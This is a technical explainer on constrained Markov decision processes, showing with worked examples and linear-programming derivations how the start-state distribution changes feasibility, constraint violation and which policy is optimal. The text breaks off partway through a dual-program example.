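# How the start-state distribution determines feasibility and optimal policies in constrained Markov decision processes

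## Constrained decision problems and what the start-state distribution does in them

A constrained Markov decision process models an agent that makes a sequence of decisions under uncertainty, collecting reward while keeping some cost within a budget. Engineers use the model in robotics, telecommunications, operations research and finance, mostly where maximising a single number would leave out something they care about. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, mentions self-driving car software, which has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort.

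The budget in such a model usually limits an average taken partly over the states in which the agent may start. Changing where episodes begin can therefore push a compliant agent over its budget, or leave the problem with no solution, even though the agent and its surroundings are unchanged.

### States, policies and values

The model without a budget is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on any earlier history. The MDP also has a start-state distribution μ, where μ(s) is the probability that an episode begins in state s.

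A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it may depend on the full history so far and may randomise. A memoryless policy (often called "stationary") depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy never randomises.

Comparing policies requires a single score for each stream of rewards. The usual score is a discounted sum, in which the reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The reward value V_r(s) of a policy is its expected discounted sum of rewards starting from state s.

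A small example from Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows how the calculation goes. There is a hub, a good state and a bad state. From the hub the agent moves to the good state with some probability q, which depends on its choice of action, and otherwise to the bad state; from either one it returns to the hub. Only the good state pays, 1 per visit. Then V_r(good) = 1 + γV_r(hub) and V_r(bad) = γV_r(hub), and substituting these into the equation for the hub gives

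V_r(hub) = γq / (1 − γ²).

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the two actions give q = 0.8 and q = 0.2. The better action yields values of 3.79 at the hub, 4.41 in the good state and 3.41 in the bad state. The worse action yields 0.95, 1.85 and 0.85.

A constrained MDP adds a second signal, a cost, which might be 1 for every step a robot spends too close to a person, or the energy that a motor draws. Costs add up in the same discounted way, and the cost value V_c(s) of a policy is the expected cumulative cost of following it from state s. The cost budget d is the upper limit. The problem is then to

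maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost at most d,

where both expectations run over the start state as well as over everything random that happens afterwards. A policy is feasible if it meets the constraint, and the problem is feasible if some policy does. Some sources write the constraint as "utility at least τ" instead. Setting utility to minus the cost, and τ to −d, turns one form into the other.

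### What the average leaves open

Sort the episodes by their first state. Among those that begin in s, the expected cost is V_c(s), and they make up a share μ(s) of the total. Hence

expected cost = Σ_s μ(s) V_c(s).

Grand-Clément derives the same identity for reward by conditioning on the first state, and the derivation also works for cost. The identity also holds for policies with memory and for undiscounted episodes of fixed length. The averaged constraint requires the sum for cost to be at most d.

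Most of the trouble with start states follows from this identity. Suppose a delivery robot starts at a quiet depot on 90% of days and beside a crowded gate on the other 10%. Its policy has an expected cost of 1 from the depot and 15 from the gate, and the budget is 3. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.4, so the policy is feasible even though its expected cost on gate days is five times the budget.

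If costs are never negative, the averaged constraint implies only that V_c(s) is at most d/μ(s), so the bound is looser for start states that occur less often. The bound is 30 for the gate and 3,000 for a start state that comes up once in a thousand episodes. For a state outside the support of μ (one with probability zero), the constraint sets no bound.

Limiting the average cost is right if the cost is electricity and one operator pays the bill for all the episodes, since it usefully lets the robot overspend on some days and save on others. The case for it is weaker when the cost is a risk to whoever is standing at the gate, because lower risk at the depot doesn't protect that person. It is also weaker when μ is not well known. A stricter alternative is to require the cost value to be at most d from every possible start state.

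### The average in current safe reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, and safe reinforcement learning tries to do so within constraints. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) write in *Safe Score Matching* that most methods that learn from live interaction maximise the average of V_r(s) over start states while holding the average of V_c(s) under a limit, which is the problem above in different notation. They object that the constraint is "aggregate over initial states and trajectories". V_c(s) already averages over the trajectories an episode can follow from s, and μ then averages V_c(s) over start states.

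A constraint on a probability still averages over start states, as a constraint on expected cost does. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, and their framework allows constraints such as "the chance of leaving the safe set during an episode is at most δ". They point out that this is not equivalent to a budget on cumulative cost. But a probability is the expectation of a quantity that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, and they take all their expectations over the start-state distribution as well as the other sources of randomness. A 5% limit on collisions can therefore be met even if the drone is certain to collide from one launch point, as long as it uses that point in no more than one flight in twenty and never collides from the others.

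A guarantee of safety in every episode can also be weaker than it sounds. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires the policy used in each training episode to have expected cost at most d. This is stronger than complying only after training has finished, but the expectation is still an average over the episode's possible start states.

The constraint a paper defines sometimes differs from the one it measures. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, defines the constraint as a cost value of at most d from all states. Its evaluation averages the total cost of a trained policy over 128 episodes and counts the policy as safe if the result is below 25. That average estimates the expected cost under the simulator's start distribution. A policy with a cost of 10 from nine tenths of the starts and 110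 from the rest would average 20 and pass, though it violates the constraint as defined. The test could not detect such a policy, though nothing suggests that any policy in the benchmark behaves this way.

### Why the start distribution is harmless without a budget

An ordinary MDP can be solved without knowing the start-state distribution μ. Grand-Clément calls a policy uniformly optimal if it is optimal for every start-state distribution, and proves that such a policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions and the discount factor is below 1. The policy can even be memoryless and deterministic, meaning that it assigns one fixed action to each state.

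The reason lies in the Bellman equation, which the best achievable values satisfy:

V(s) = the largest, over actions, of (expected immediate reward + γ × expected V of the next state).

μ does not appear in it. The equation compares actions in one state at a time, and choosing the best action in one state never makes it harder to do well from another. In the hub example the better action raised the value of all three states together, so no mixture of starts could favour the worse one.

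A policy can be optimal for μ and still choose suboptimal actions in a state that has probability zero under μ and that the agent never reaches later. If μ gives every state positive probability, every optimal policy is uniformly optimal, because a shortfall in any state would lower the average.

The argument fails when the budget applies to the average cost, because the best choices for different start states then depend on each other. Cost incurred from the depot leaves less of the budget for the gate, and μ determines how much less. If one episode in ten starts at the gate, cutting the gate's cost value by 10 lowers the average by 1, whereas if half of them start there, the same cut lowers it by 5. The rewards are weighted by μ in the same way, but the budget d stays fixed when μ changes, so the amount of cost the agent must give up changes. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced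 Preferences* (2011) finds the same dependence between states for agents that need limited resources, such as a truck and a forklift, to carry out their actions, and shows that a uniformly optimal policy need not exist for them.

All this applies only when the constraint binds, meaning that the policy with the most reward would exceed the budget. If that policy has a cost value of at most d from every start state, the budget changes nothing and μ remains irrelevant. But a constraint can bind under one μ and be slack under another. *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (2023) gives this dependence on μ as the reason most of the literature fixes a start state or a distribution over start states before posing the problem.

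### Three ways a new start distribution does damage

It helps to keep three failures apart, because they call for different remedies.

A change in μ can push a fixed policy over budget because it changes the weights on the policy's cost values. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, note that for a fixed policy the constraint is linear in the start distribution, so a flat boundary separates the distributions under which the policy complies from those under which it doesn't. If the delivery robot starts at the gate with probability w, its average cost is 1 + 14w, which stays within the budget of 3 as long as w is at most 1/7. Only a policy whose cost value is at most d from every possible start state complies under every μ.

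Tercan and Ozay show the mechanism in a simulated pendulum that the agent has to hold upright within an energy budget. When the pendulum starts near the top, it needs hardly any torque. A policy optimised for such starts can therefore use very strong torque in other positions, because the pendulum is seldom in them. The same policy usually exceeds the budget when the starts are moved elsewhere, even though it was optimal for the original start distribution.

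The problem itself can become infeasible, so that no policy meets the budget. To check for this with a single cost, forget the reward and minimise the cost alone. That is an ordinary MDP, so by the theorem above one policy has the lowest possible cost value from every state at once. The constrained problem is feasible exactly when the μ-average of those lowest values is at most d. Suppose that the lowest cost values for the robot are 1 from the depot and 8 from the gate. The cheapest possible average is 1 + 7w, and the problem is feasible up to w = 2/7. Between 1/7 and 2/7 the old policy breaks the budget but a more careful one would keep it. Above 2/7 retraining is useless, and someone has to raise the budget, change the robot or stop sending it to the gate. (With several costs, each with its own budget, the policy that is cheapest for one may be expensive for another, and the check needs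 more than a single minimisation.)

The best policy can also change while the old one remains feasible. If gate starts become rarer than one in ten, the robot's policy leaves more of its budget unused. A policy with higher cost and higher reward may now fit, in which case the old one is safe but no longer optimal. This is the mildest failure for an operator, since it loses only reward, but it may be the most awkward for algorithm designers. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) could not reuse convergence proofs from a related class of games, because those proofs solve the problem state by state and rely on a policy that is optimal from all states together. They had to build a proof that treats the policy as a whole, for one given start distribution.

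## Small examples of infeasibility, violation and a changing best policy

Two start states and one decision are enough to produce infeasibility, violation and a changing best policy. The states are H (hazard) and S (safe). Every episode lasts one step, and the cost budget d is 1. An episode that starts in H has cost 4 and reward 0, whatever the agent does. From S, the agent can go slow, with cost 0 and reward 0, or go fast, with cost 2 and reward 1.

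Let h be the probability of starting in H, and let q be the probability with which the policy goes fast from S. Then

average cost = 4h + 2(1 − h)q,

average reward = (1 − h)q.

Going slow every time gives the lowest possible cost, 4h, so the problem is feasible only if h is at most 1/4. Within that range more speed always brings more reward, so the best policy spends the whole budget. Setting the average cost equal to 1 and solving for q gives

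q = (1 − 4h) / (2(1 − h)),

and the best reward is then (1 − 4h)/2. The last column of the table follows a policy that someone tuned to h = 0.1 and then left alone.

| h | Lowest possible cost | Best probability of "fast" | Best reward | Cost of the policy tuned to h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1/3 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
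| 0.3 | 1.2 | none complies | – | 1.67 |

At h = 0.2, the old policy exceeds the cost limit by a third, entirely because more episodes start in H. Its expected cost is still 2/3 from S and 4 from H. A slower policy would meet the limit. At h = 0.3, no policy can meet it, because even always going slow has an expected cost of 1.2. At h = 0, the old policy is well within the limit, but it earns a reward of 0.33 when 0.5 is achievable.

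The agent cannot reduce the cost of H, so it can meet the budget only by reducing the cost of S. When h rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the best reward falls by two thirds, from 0.3 to 0.1, although four in five episodes still begin in S. Without a budget, it would fall only from 0.9 to 0.8.

The direction of the change matters too. A policy optimised for h = 0.2 still complies at h = 0.1, with a cost of 0.625, but it earns a reward of only 0.11 of a possible 0.3. Tercan and Ozay found something similar in their 2,500-state pendulum. Policies optimised for starts at the bottom, or for starts spread evenly over all positions, complied under a wider range of start distributions than the policy optimised for upright starts. They also used torque sparingly, sometimes more sparingly than they had to, and usually earned slightly less reward.

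### A budget that some policy can always meet

In the hazard example the same starts that push the old policy over budget eventually make the budget unattainable. An example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* separates these two failures. In the left state, L, the agent either stays, with no reward and no cost, or moves right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. In the right state, R, it has no choice. It stays there and collects a reward of 1 and a cost of −1 at every step, which amounts to a credit. The budget is 0, so on average the credits have to cover the moves. (The original puts this as a utility of at least 0, with the signs reversed.)

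Take γ = 0, so that only the first step counts. Let β be the probability of starting in L, and p the probability of staying there. Then

average cost = β(1 − p) − (1 − β),

average reward = β(1 − p) + (1 − β).

The cost is at most 0 when 1 − p is at most (1 − β)/β, which is the same as

p ≥ (2β − 1)/β.

Reward falls as p rises, so the best policy uses the smallest p that satisfies the constraint. If β is at most 1/2, the smallest such p is 0, and the agent always moves. If β is above 1/2, the best p is (2β − 1)/β, which changes with β, so no memoryless policy is uniformly optimal.

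Suppose that a share β = 0.6 of episodes start in L. The best policy stays with probability 1/3. Its moves cost 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, the R starts contribute a credit of 0.4, and the reward is 0.8. If β rises to 0.9 and the policy is unchanged, the moves cost 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 and the credit falls to 0.1, so the policy is 0.5 over budget, with a reward of 0.7. The best compliant policy at β = 0.9 stays with probability 8/9 and has a reward of 0.2.

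An operator who watched only the reward would see it fall from 0.8 to 0.7 and might not suspect a problem. The reward stays this high because the policy exceeds its budget. Likewise, in the hazard example at h = 0.2, the old policy earns 0.27, while the best policy that satisfies the constraint earns 0.1.

The policy of always staying in L has cost −(1 − β), which is never above 0, so the left-right problem is feasible for every start distribution. Retraining can therefore always fix a violation in this problem, which is not true of the hazard example once h exceeds 1/4.

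Ding and colleagues assume in their convergence proofs that some policy satisfies the constraint with slack, which also depends on μ. The largest slack any policy can achieve is 1 − β in the left-right example and 1 − 4h in the hazard example. At β = 1 and at h = 1/4, some policy still meets the budget, but with no slack, so the assumption fails.

Setting γ to 0 makes the arithmetic easy, and it is fair to ask whether it also creates the problem. Ding and colleagues work out the discounted case. Moving right costs 1 now and brings credits worth γ/(1 − γ) later, so its net cost is

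1 − γ/(1 − γ) = (1 − 2γ)/(1 − γ).

When γ is at least 1/2, the later credits fully offset the move, so moving at once is feasible and best from every start, whatever μ is. For smaller γ, moving at once complies as long as β is at most 1/(2(1 − γ)). That threshold is 1/2 when γ = 0 and 2/3 when γ = 1/4, so a longer horizon shrinks the range of start distributions for which moving at once violates the constraint. But this depends on R giving credits forever. In the hazard example nothing later offsets the 4, and adding steps to the episode would help only if they brought credits.

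### Optimal from each start state, but not for a mixture

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on Markov decision processes, Feinberg and Shwartz discuss policies that are optimal from every start state and policies that are optimal for every start distribution. They note that the two properties are equivalent for a single objective that adds up rewards. The properties are no longer equivalent when there is a limit on the average.

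In the left-right example with γ = 0, the best policy always stays if all episodes start in L, and every policy does equally well if all of them start in R. Always staying is therefore optimal for each start state alone, but never for a mixture of the two. With a mixture, it leaves the credits from R starts unspent and earns 1 − β, while the best policy earns 1 for β up to 1/2 and 2(1 − β) above that.

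This gain from pooling is general. Tercan and Ozay prove that the best achievable reward is a concave function of the start distribution, so the optimum for a mixture of two distributions is at least as high as the corresponding average of their separate optima. They also show that the feasible start distributions form a convex set, so any mixture of two feasible distributions is feasible. Both examples fit these results. In the hazard example, the feasible values of h form the interval from 0 to 1/4, and the best reward falls linearly, which still counts as concave. In the left-right example, every β is feasible, and the best reward is constant up to 1/2 and then falls.

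Letting the policy depend on the start state doesn't restore a uniformly optimal policy either. Tercan and Ozay suggest that when only the start distribution is uncertain, such a policy can be robust to all start distributions. Finding it requires solving a separate problem for each start state. The resulting policy satisfies the constraint whenever each start state is feasible by itself, but it can sacrifice reward. In the left-right example with γ = 0, the method produces the policy that always stays, which earns half of the best reward for every β between 1/2 and 1. In the hazard example, it produces no policy, because an episode from H incurs a cost of 4 and the budget is 1.

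The difficulty is greater for an agent that must use a deterministic memoryless policy. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) considers such an agent under a limit on risk and finds that the problem is generally well defined only for a single start state of interest, because there may be no such policy that is optimal for several start states at once.

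### Why the best policy has to randomise

In the left-right example with β = 0.6, a deterministic policy can either always stay or always move. Always staying earns 0.4 and leaves a credit of 0.4 unused. Always moving uses 0.6, which is 0.2 more than the available credit. Moving with probability 2/3 uses the credit exactly and earns 0.8, twice as much as always staying. Ding and colleagues show that the best memoryless policy is unique for every β from 1/2 to 1 and is random except at the two endpoints, so no deterministic policy can match it between them.

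Requiring a deterministic policy can reduce the reward from nearly the highest possible to the lowest. When β is just above 1/2, the compliant deterministic policy earns about 0.5, the least that any policy can earn at that β. The best random policy earns almost 1, close to what the agent would earn with no budget. Requiring a deterministic policy also makes the reward change abruptly with μ. At β = 1/2 the agent may always move and earns 1, but with slightly more L starts it must always stay and earns about 0.5. With randomisation the reward declines gradually, so a small error in the estimate of β has little effect on it.

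*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a feasible problem with M constraints has an optimal memoryless policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With one constraint, the policy therefore needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

Even so, a memoryless policy may have to draw a random action each time it visits that state. The same paper shows that a policy whose rule may change over time can instead randomise early and become deterministic from some step onward. The left-right example with γ = 1/4 and β = 7/9 has an optimal policy of each kind. The memoryless one stays in L with probability 1/2, so it randomises at every step until the agent moves. The other randomises only at the first step, moving with probability 4/7 and otherwise staying in L forever. Both earn the same expected reward and have an average cost of exactly 0.

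These results assume that reward and cost have the same discount factor. If the factors differ, the best policy may have to change over time. According to *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, some optimal policy is deterministic and memoryless after a certain step, but before that it may randomise and may depend on the time.

A fixed schedule can sometimes replace random choice. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* treats long-run averages of reward and cost instead of discounted sums, and proves that with one constraint, a round-robin policy, which takes actions in turn instead of drawing them at random, is optimal. It assumes that under any deterministic policy the agent eventually settles into the same set of states wherever it starts, so long-run averages don't depend on μ and none of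 the three failures can occur. In the hazard example, an operator could use a similar schedule across episodes. At h = 0.1, going fast on every third start from S gives the same long-run average cost as going fast with probability 1/3.

Engineers still have reasons to want a deterministic policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the example of a website that randomly chooses what each customer sees. The operator would find the outcome hard to reproduce, explain and take responsibility for, and self-driving cars raise the same problems. Controlled pseudorandom numbers help with reproducibility but not with explanation or responsibility.

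Ruling out randomness also makes the problem much harder to solve. With several constraints, even deciding whether some deterministic memoryless policy is feasible is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a round trip along the arrows in a network of N points can visit each point exactly once. The points become states and the arrows become actions. The agent starts at one point and receives a reward of 1 each time it leaves that point. A deterministic policy that returns after m steps has the value 1/(1 − γ^m). Two constraints, an upper and a lower bound, can force this value to equal 1/(1 − γ^N), so the agent must take exactly N steps to return. It can't repeat a point on the way, because a deterministic memoryless policy that did so would loop forever without returning to the start. A policy is therefore feasible exactly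 when it makes a round trip that visits every point once. If the agent may randomise, linear programming can efficiently decide whether a feasible policy exists.

### A best policy that changes without any randomness

In the examples so far, the optimal policies are randomised and depend on the start distribution, but a deterministic optimal policy can also depend on it. In *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences*, Dmitri Dolgov and Edmund Durfee describe a delivery business whose budget limits what equipment it can own, regardless of how often it uses that equipment.

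The truck is new, in its second year, or broken. Delivering furniture pays 5 a year and does the truck negligible damage. Delivering appliances pays 10 but wears the truck out. A new truck doing this work is certain to get through its first year, but in later years it has a 10% chance of breaking down. Servicing a second-year truck makes it as good as new and leaves a profit of 9 for that year. Repairing a broken truck does the same but leaves a profit of only 1. The discount factor is 0.9.

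Every kind of work needs the truck, which costs 2. Appliances also need a forklift, which costs 3, and repairs need a mechanic, who costs 4. The budget is 8, so the business can afford any two of these but not all three, which cost 9. It earns nothing without the truck, so the two sensible choices are the truck with the forklift and the truck with the mechanic. The table gives the expected discounted profit of the best policy under each, with the full set for comparison.

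| Resources | Price | Start with a new truck | Start in the second year | Start with a broken truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and forklift | 5 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 0 |
| Truck and mechanic | 6 | 50 | 54 | 46 |
| All three | 9 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 86.7 |

With the forklift, the business delivers appliances one year and services the truck the next, so the truck never breaks. Starting with a new truck, the value is v = 10 + 0.9 × (9 + 0.9v), so v = 95.3. If the truck starts out broken, the business with the forklift can do nothing. With the mechanic, the business repairs the truck and then delivers furniture forever, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46.

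The better purchase depends on how likely the truck is to start broken. If it starts broken with probability w and new otherwise, the forklift is worth 95.3(1 − w) and the mechanic is worth 50 − 4w. The forklift is better when w is below about 0.496, and the mechanic is better above that. No policy is best in both ranges, so none is uniformly optimal.

The equipment costs the same wherever the business starts, so changing μ can change which policy is best but can't push a policy over budget or make the problem infeasible. Randomising wouldn't help, because a business needs the forklift whether it delivers appliances every other year or once in a hundred years. Dolgov and Durfee prove that some deterministic memoryless policy is always optimal in problems of this kind. If the limit applied to expected use instead, rare actions would count little towards it and the best policies would in general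 randomise.

As in the other examples, one budget covers several states, so being able to repair a broken truck means giving up appliances when the truck is new. Dolgov and Durfee point out that the agent's state does not record which resources it holds. Adding them to the state turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of resources. In this small case, a budget of 9 would also work, because the business could buy all three resources and one policy would be best from every start.

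## Where the start-state distribution enters the linear program

In the examples so far, the unknown was a probability of staying, moving or going fast, and the start-state distribution μ appeared throughout the formulas for reward and cost. With different unknowns, any constrained MDP with finitely many states and actions can be written as a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of the unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. μ then appears in only one place, and that place determines how it affects feasibility and the best policy.

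### Counting visits

The new unknowns are expected numbers of visits. The occupancy measure of a policy assigns to each state s and action a the number

x(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t × Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step t),

where the probability covers the random start as well as everything that happens afterwards. A visit at step t counts as γ^t of a visit, just as a reward at step t counts as γ^t of a reward. Over all pairs the counts add up to 1/(1 − γ). *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* multiplies them by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1, which only changes the scale.

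Each visit to (s, a) brings reward r(s, a) and cost c(s, a), so

expected reward = Σ r(s, a) x(s, a),

expected cost = Σ c(s, a) x(s, a).

Both are linear in the visit counts but usually not in the policy's action probabilities. In the left-right example, Ding and colleagues calculate that an agent that starts in L and stays there with probability p at each step has a reward value of (1 − p)/((1 − γ)(1 − γp)), which is nonlinear in p unless γ is 0.

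Not every list of numbers is an occupancy measure, because an agent has to get to a state before it can act there. Write x(s) for the total count of s over all actions. The agent is in s at step 0 only if the episode begins there, which has probability μ(s). To be in s at a later step, it must have been in some state s′ one step before, taken some action a′ and landed in s. Separating step 0 from the rest, and taking one factor γ out of the rest, gives

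x(s) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over all s′ and a′. These are the flow equations, one for each state: visits equal starts plus discounted arrivals. Moving the arrivals to the left leaves μ(s) alone on the right-hand side. Everything on the left depends on γ and on how the surroundings respond to actions, and neither changes when episodes begin somewhere else.

Take the left-right example with γ = 1/4 and a probability β = 7/9 of starting in L. The flow equations are

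x(L, stay) + x(L, move) = 7/9 + x(L, stay)/4,

x(R) = 2/9 + x(L, move)/4 + x(R)/4.

Setting all three counts to 4/9 satisfies both. Moves and visits to R each bring a reward of 1, so the total reward is 8/9, and their costs of 1 and −1 cancel.

The two optimal policies found earlier for this case have the same occupancy measure, and so the same reward and cost. The first stays in L with probability 1/2 at every step. The second moves at the first step with probability 4/7 and otherwise stays forever. It makes 7/9 × 4/7 = 4/9 of a move on average, and the one third of its episodes that stay in L contribute 1/3 × 4/3 = 4/9 of a stay, which matches the averages for the first policy.

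Fixed-length episodes require a separate set of counts for each step. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) uses a version in which μ appears only in the equations for the first step. From the second step onward, the visits to a state equal the arrivals from the step before.

### From visit counts back to a policy

The counts determine a policy, which takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a)/x(s). In the example above, the probability of staying is (4/9)/(8/9) = 1/2.

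This works for any non-negative solution of the flow equations. Once the action probabilities are fixed, the flow equations become a linear system for the totals x(s), which has exactly one solution because γ is below 1. The totals we began with and the totals the new policy produces both solve this system, so they must be equal. Every policy with memory therefore has a memoryless policy with the same reward and cost, so a search for the best policy can be limited to memoryless ones.

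However, the copy is only good for the μ used to construct it. Suppose the delivery robot reaches a corridor one step after leaving either the depot or the gate, and the original policy goes fast there after depot starts and slow after gate starts. If 90% of episodes begin at the depot, the memoryless copy goes fast in the corridor with probability 0.9, wherever the robot started. If every episode instead begins at the gate, the original policy always goes slow in the corridor, but the copy still goes fast with probability 0.9.

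For a state the agent never visits, the division gives zero over zero and is undefined. Tercan and Ozay note that the policy there is arbitrary because the agent can't reach the state, but this is true under the given μ and may not be under another. If all left-right episodes begin in R, both counts for L are zero, and the linear program doesn't determine whether the agent should move or stay there. Code must still specify some policy for L. If it specifies "move" and γ is 0, the first episode that begins in L incurs a cost of 1, which exceeds the budget of 0. A policy can therefore fail under a new start distribution because the original problem didn't determine its behaviour in states the agent couldn't reach.

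Giving every state a positive start probability ensures that the program chooses an action for every state, since the flow equations imply that x(s) is at least μ(s). That action can still incur a cost. With 1% of episodes starting in L, the program chooses to move from L because the credits from R easily offset the cost. Small start probabilities also cause numerical trouble, since dividing by a small total magnifies any error in the counts. Ding and colleagues convert approximate counts into policies, and their bound on the resulting error is inversely proportional to the smallest start probability.

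### The program and how hard it is to solve

The whole constrained problem is now

maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d,

x(s) − γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) = μ(s) for every state s,

and x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a.

Each further cost adds one inequality. If a linear program of this kind has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of its feasible set. With n states and M budgets, at most n + M unknowns are positive at a corner, because there can be no more positive unknowns than equations and inequalities, not counting the conditions x ≥ 0. If the agent visits every state, each state has at least one positive unknown, which leaves at most M for extra actions. So with one budget, an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most one state.

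Changing μ changes the right-hand side of the linear program and, in general, its solution. Computing each solution takes relatively little work, but for decades the known efficient methods needed a number of arithmetic steps that grew with the number of digits in the data. In 2020, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* listed as an open question whether constrained MDPs with a fixed discount factor have a strongly polynomial algorithm, one without that dependence. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released such an algorithm for all linear programs on 24 November 2026. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts finding one among the two big open problems in optimization. Since a constrained MDP is a linear program of modest size, the answer to the 2020 question is yes.

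The linear program can't require a policy to be deterministic. A deterministic policy has at most one positive count in each state, and this condition isn't linear because averaging the counts of two deterministic policies usually gives the counts of a policy that randomises. Eugene Feinberg proved in *Constrained discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000) that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, using the link described above to round trips through a network. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* also cites Feinberg's theorem that, with m states and 2m − 1 constraints, each with its own discount factor, deciding feasibility is NP-hard even among memoryless policies that may randomise. Each discount factor gives different visit counts, so a single x can't represent them all.

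Near-optimal deterministic policies are easier to find. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives a scheme that finds them in time that grows only polynomially as the tolerance shrinks. Whether such a scheme exists under an expected-cost budget had been an open question for nearly 25 years.

### The geometry of start distributions

The possible start distributions form a simplex, which is a line segment for two states and a triangle for three. Each corner corresponds to one state and is the distribution under which every episode begins in that state.

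For a fixed policy, the average cost is linear in the start-state distribution μ. The policy therefore meets the cost limit d when μ lies on one side of a hyperplane through the simplex, the side that contains the corners where V_c(s) ≤ d.

With a single cost, the start-state distributions for which *some* policy meets the constraint also lie on one side of a hyperplane, which is set by the cost-minimising policy. For the delivery robot, the two hyperplanes are the limits of 1/7 and 2/7 on the share of starts at the gate.

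Several costs can leave no single policy that complies wherever compliance is possible. Suppose a robot has a budget of 1 for energy and another of 1 for noise. From start A, it can take a route that uses 3 units of energy or a route that makes 3 units of noise. From B, its only route uses 2 units of energy. From C, it incurs no cost. Let a and b be the probabilities of starting in A and B, and let q be the probability of choosing the energy route from A. Then

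energy = 3aq + 2b,

noise = 3a(1 − q).

Some q satisfies both budgets exactly when b ≤ 1/2 and 3a + 2b ≤ 2. The feasible region is a triangle cut by two lines that meet at a = 1/3 and b = 1/2. At that point the robot must always take the noisy route from A, but at a = 2/3 and b = 0 it must take each route half the time. Checking each cost separately would be misleading, because the lowest possible energy is 2b and the lowest possible noise is 0. Both checks therefore succeed at a = 1, even though every episode incurs a total cost of 3 units and the two budgets together allow only 2.

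Tercan and Ozay proved that the feasible region is always convex and that the best reward is concave in μ. Both results can be seen from the visit counts. If we average the counts from solutions for two start distributions, the averaged counts satisfy the flow equations for the averaged start distribution. Their cost is the average of two costs that are each at most d, so it is also at most d. Their reward is the average of the two rewards, so the best policy for the averaged start distribution earns at least that much.

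Averaging counts is different from averaging policies. In the left-right example with γ = 0, the best policy always moves at β = 1/2 and always stays at β = 1. At the midpoint, β = 3/4, averaging the two policies gives a 1/2 probability of moving. The resulting cost of 0.375 exceeds the budget, since the credit is only 0.25. Averaging the counts gives 0.25 for moving and 0.5 for staying, so the probability of moving is 1/3. This policy meets the budget exactly and is the best one there.

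Without a budget, the best reward is linear in μ, not just concave. It equals Σ μ(s) V(s), where V(s) is the highest reward value from s, because a single policy achieves V(s) from every s. In the left-right example with γ = 0, the best reward without a budget is 1 for every β. With the budget, it falls below 1 when β exceeds 1/2, because the budget then binds.

### The dual program and the price of cost

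Every linear program has a companion called its dual, with one unknown for each constraint of the original program. If the original has a best solution, the dual has the same optimal value. Here the dual has an unknown W(s) for each flow equation and a Lagrange multiplier λ for the budget, and it is to

minimise Σ μ(s) W(s) + λd

subject to W(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′) for every s and a,

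and λ ≥ 0.

The inequalities resemble the Bellman equation for an ordinary MDP whose reward is r − λc, that is, reward minus a charge of λ for each unit of cost. For a given λ, the smallest W that satisfies them is the best value function of that MDP. Call it V_λ. All that remains is to choose the λ ≥ 0 that minimises

Σ μ(s) V_λ(s) + λd.

μ appears in what the dual minimises and nowhere in its constraints. A dual solution for one start distribution therefore satisfies the constraints for every other, and Tercan and Ozay use this to bound the reward under a new μ. The dual also gives another proof of concavity, since for each λ the expression is linear in μ, and the minimum of a set of linear functions is concave.

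The same form explains why uniformly optimal policies exist when there is no budget. λ then drops out, and V is the smallest permitted W in every state, so it minimises Σ μ(s) W(s) whatever the weights μ(s) are. With a budget, raising λ may lower the expression for some start states and raise it for others. A small increase in λ changes the total, per unit of λ, by d minus the average cost of the policy that is optimal for that λ. The total therefore falls as long as the average cost exceeds d, and the best λ is the value at which the average cost stops exceeding d. Both the average cost and the best λ depend on μ.

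In the left-right example with γ = 0 and d = 0, the charge makes a move from L worth 1 − λ, while staying is worth 0. A start in R is worth 1 + λ, because its cost is −1. The dual then minimises

β × max(0, 1 − λ) + (1 − β)(1 + λ).

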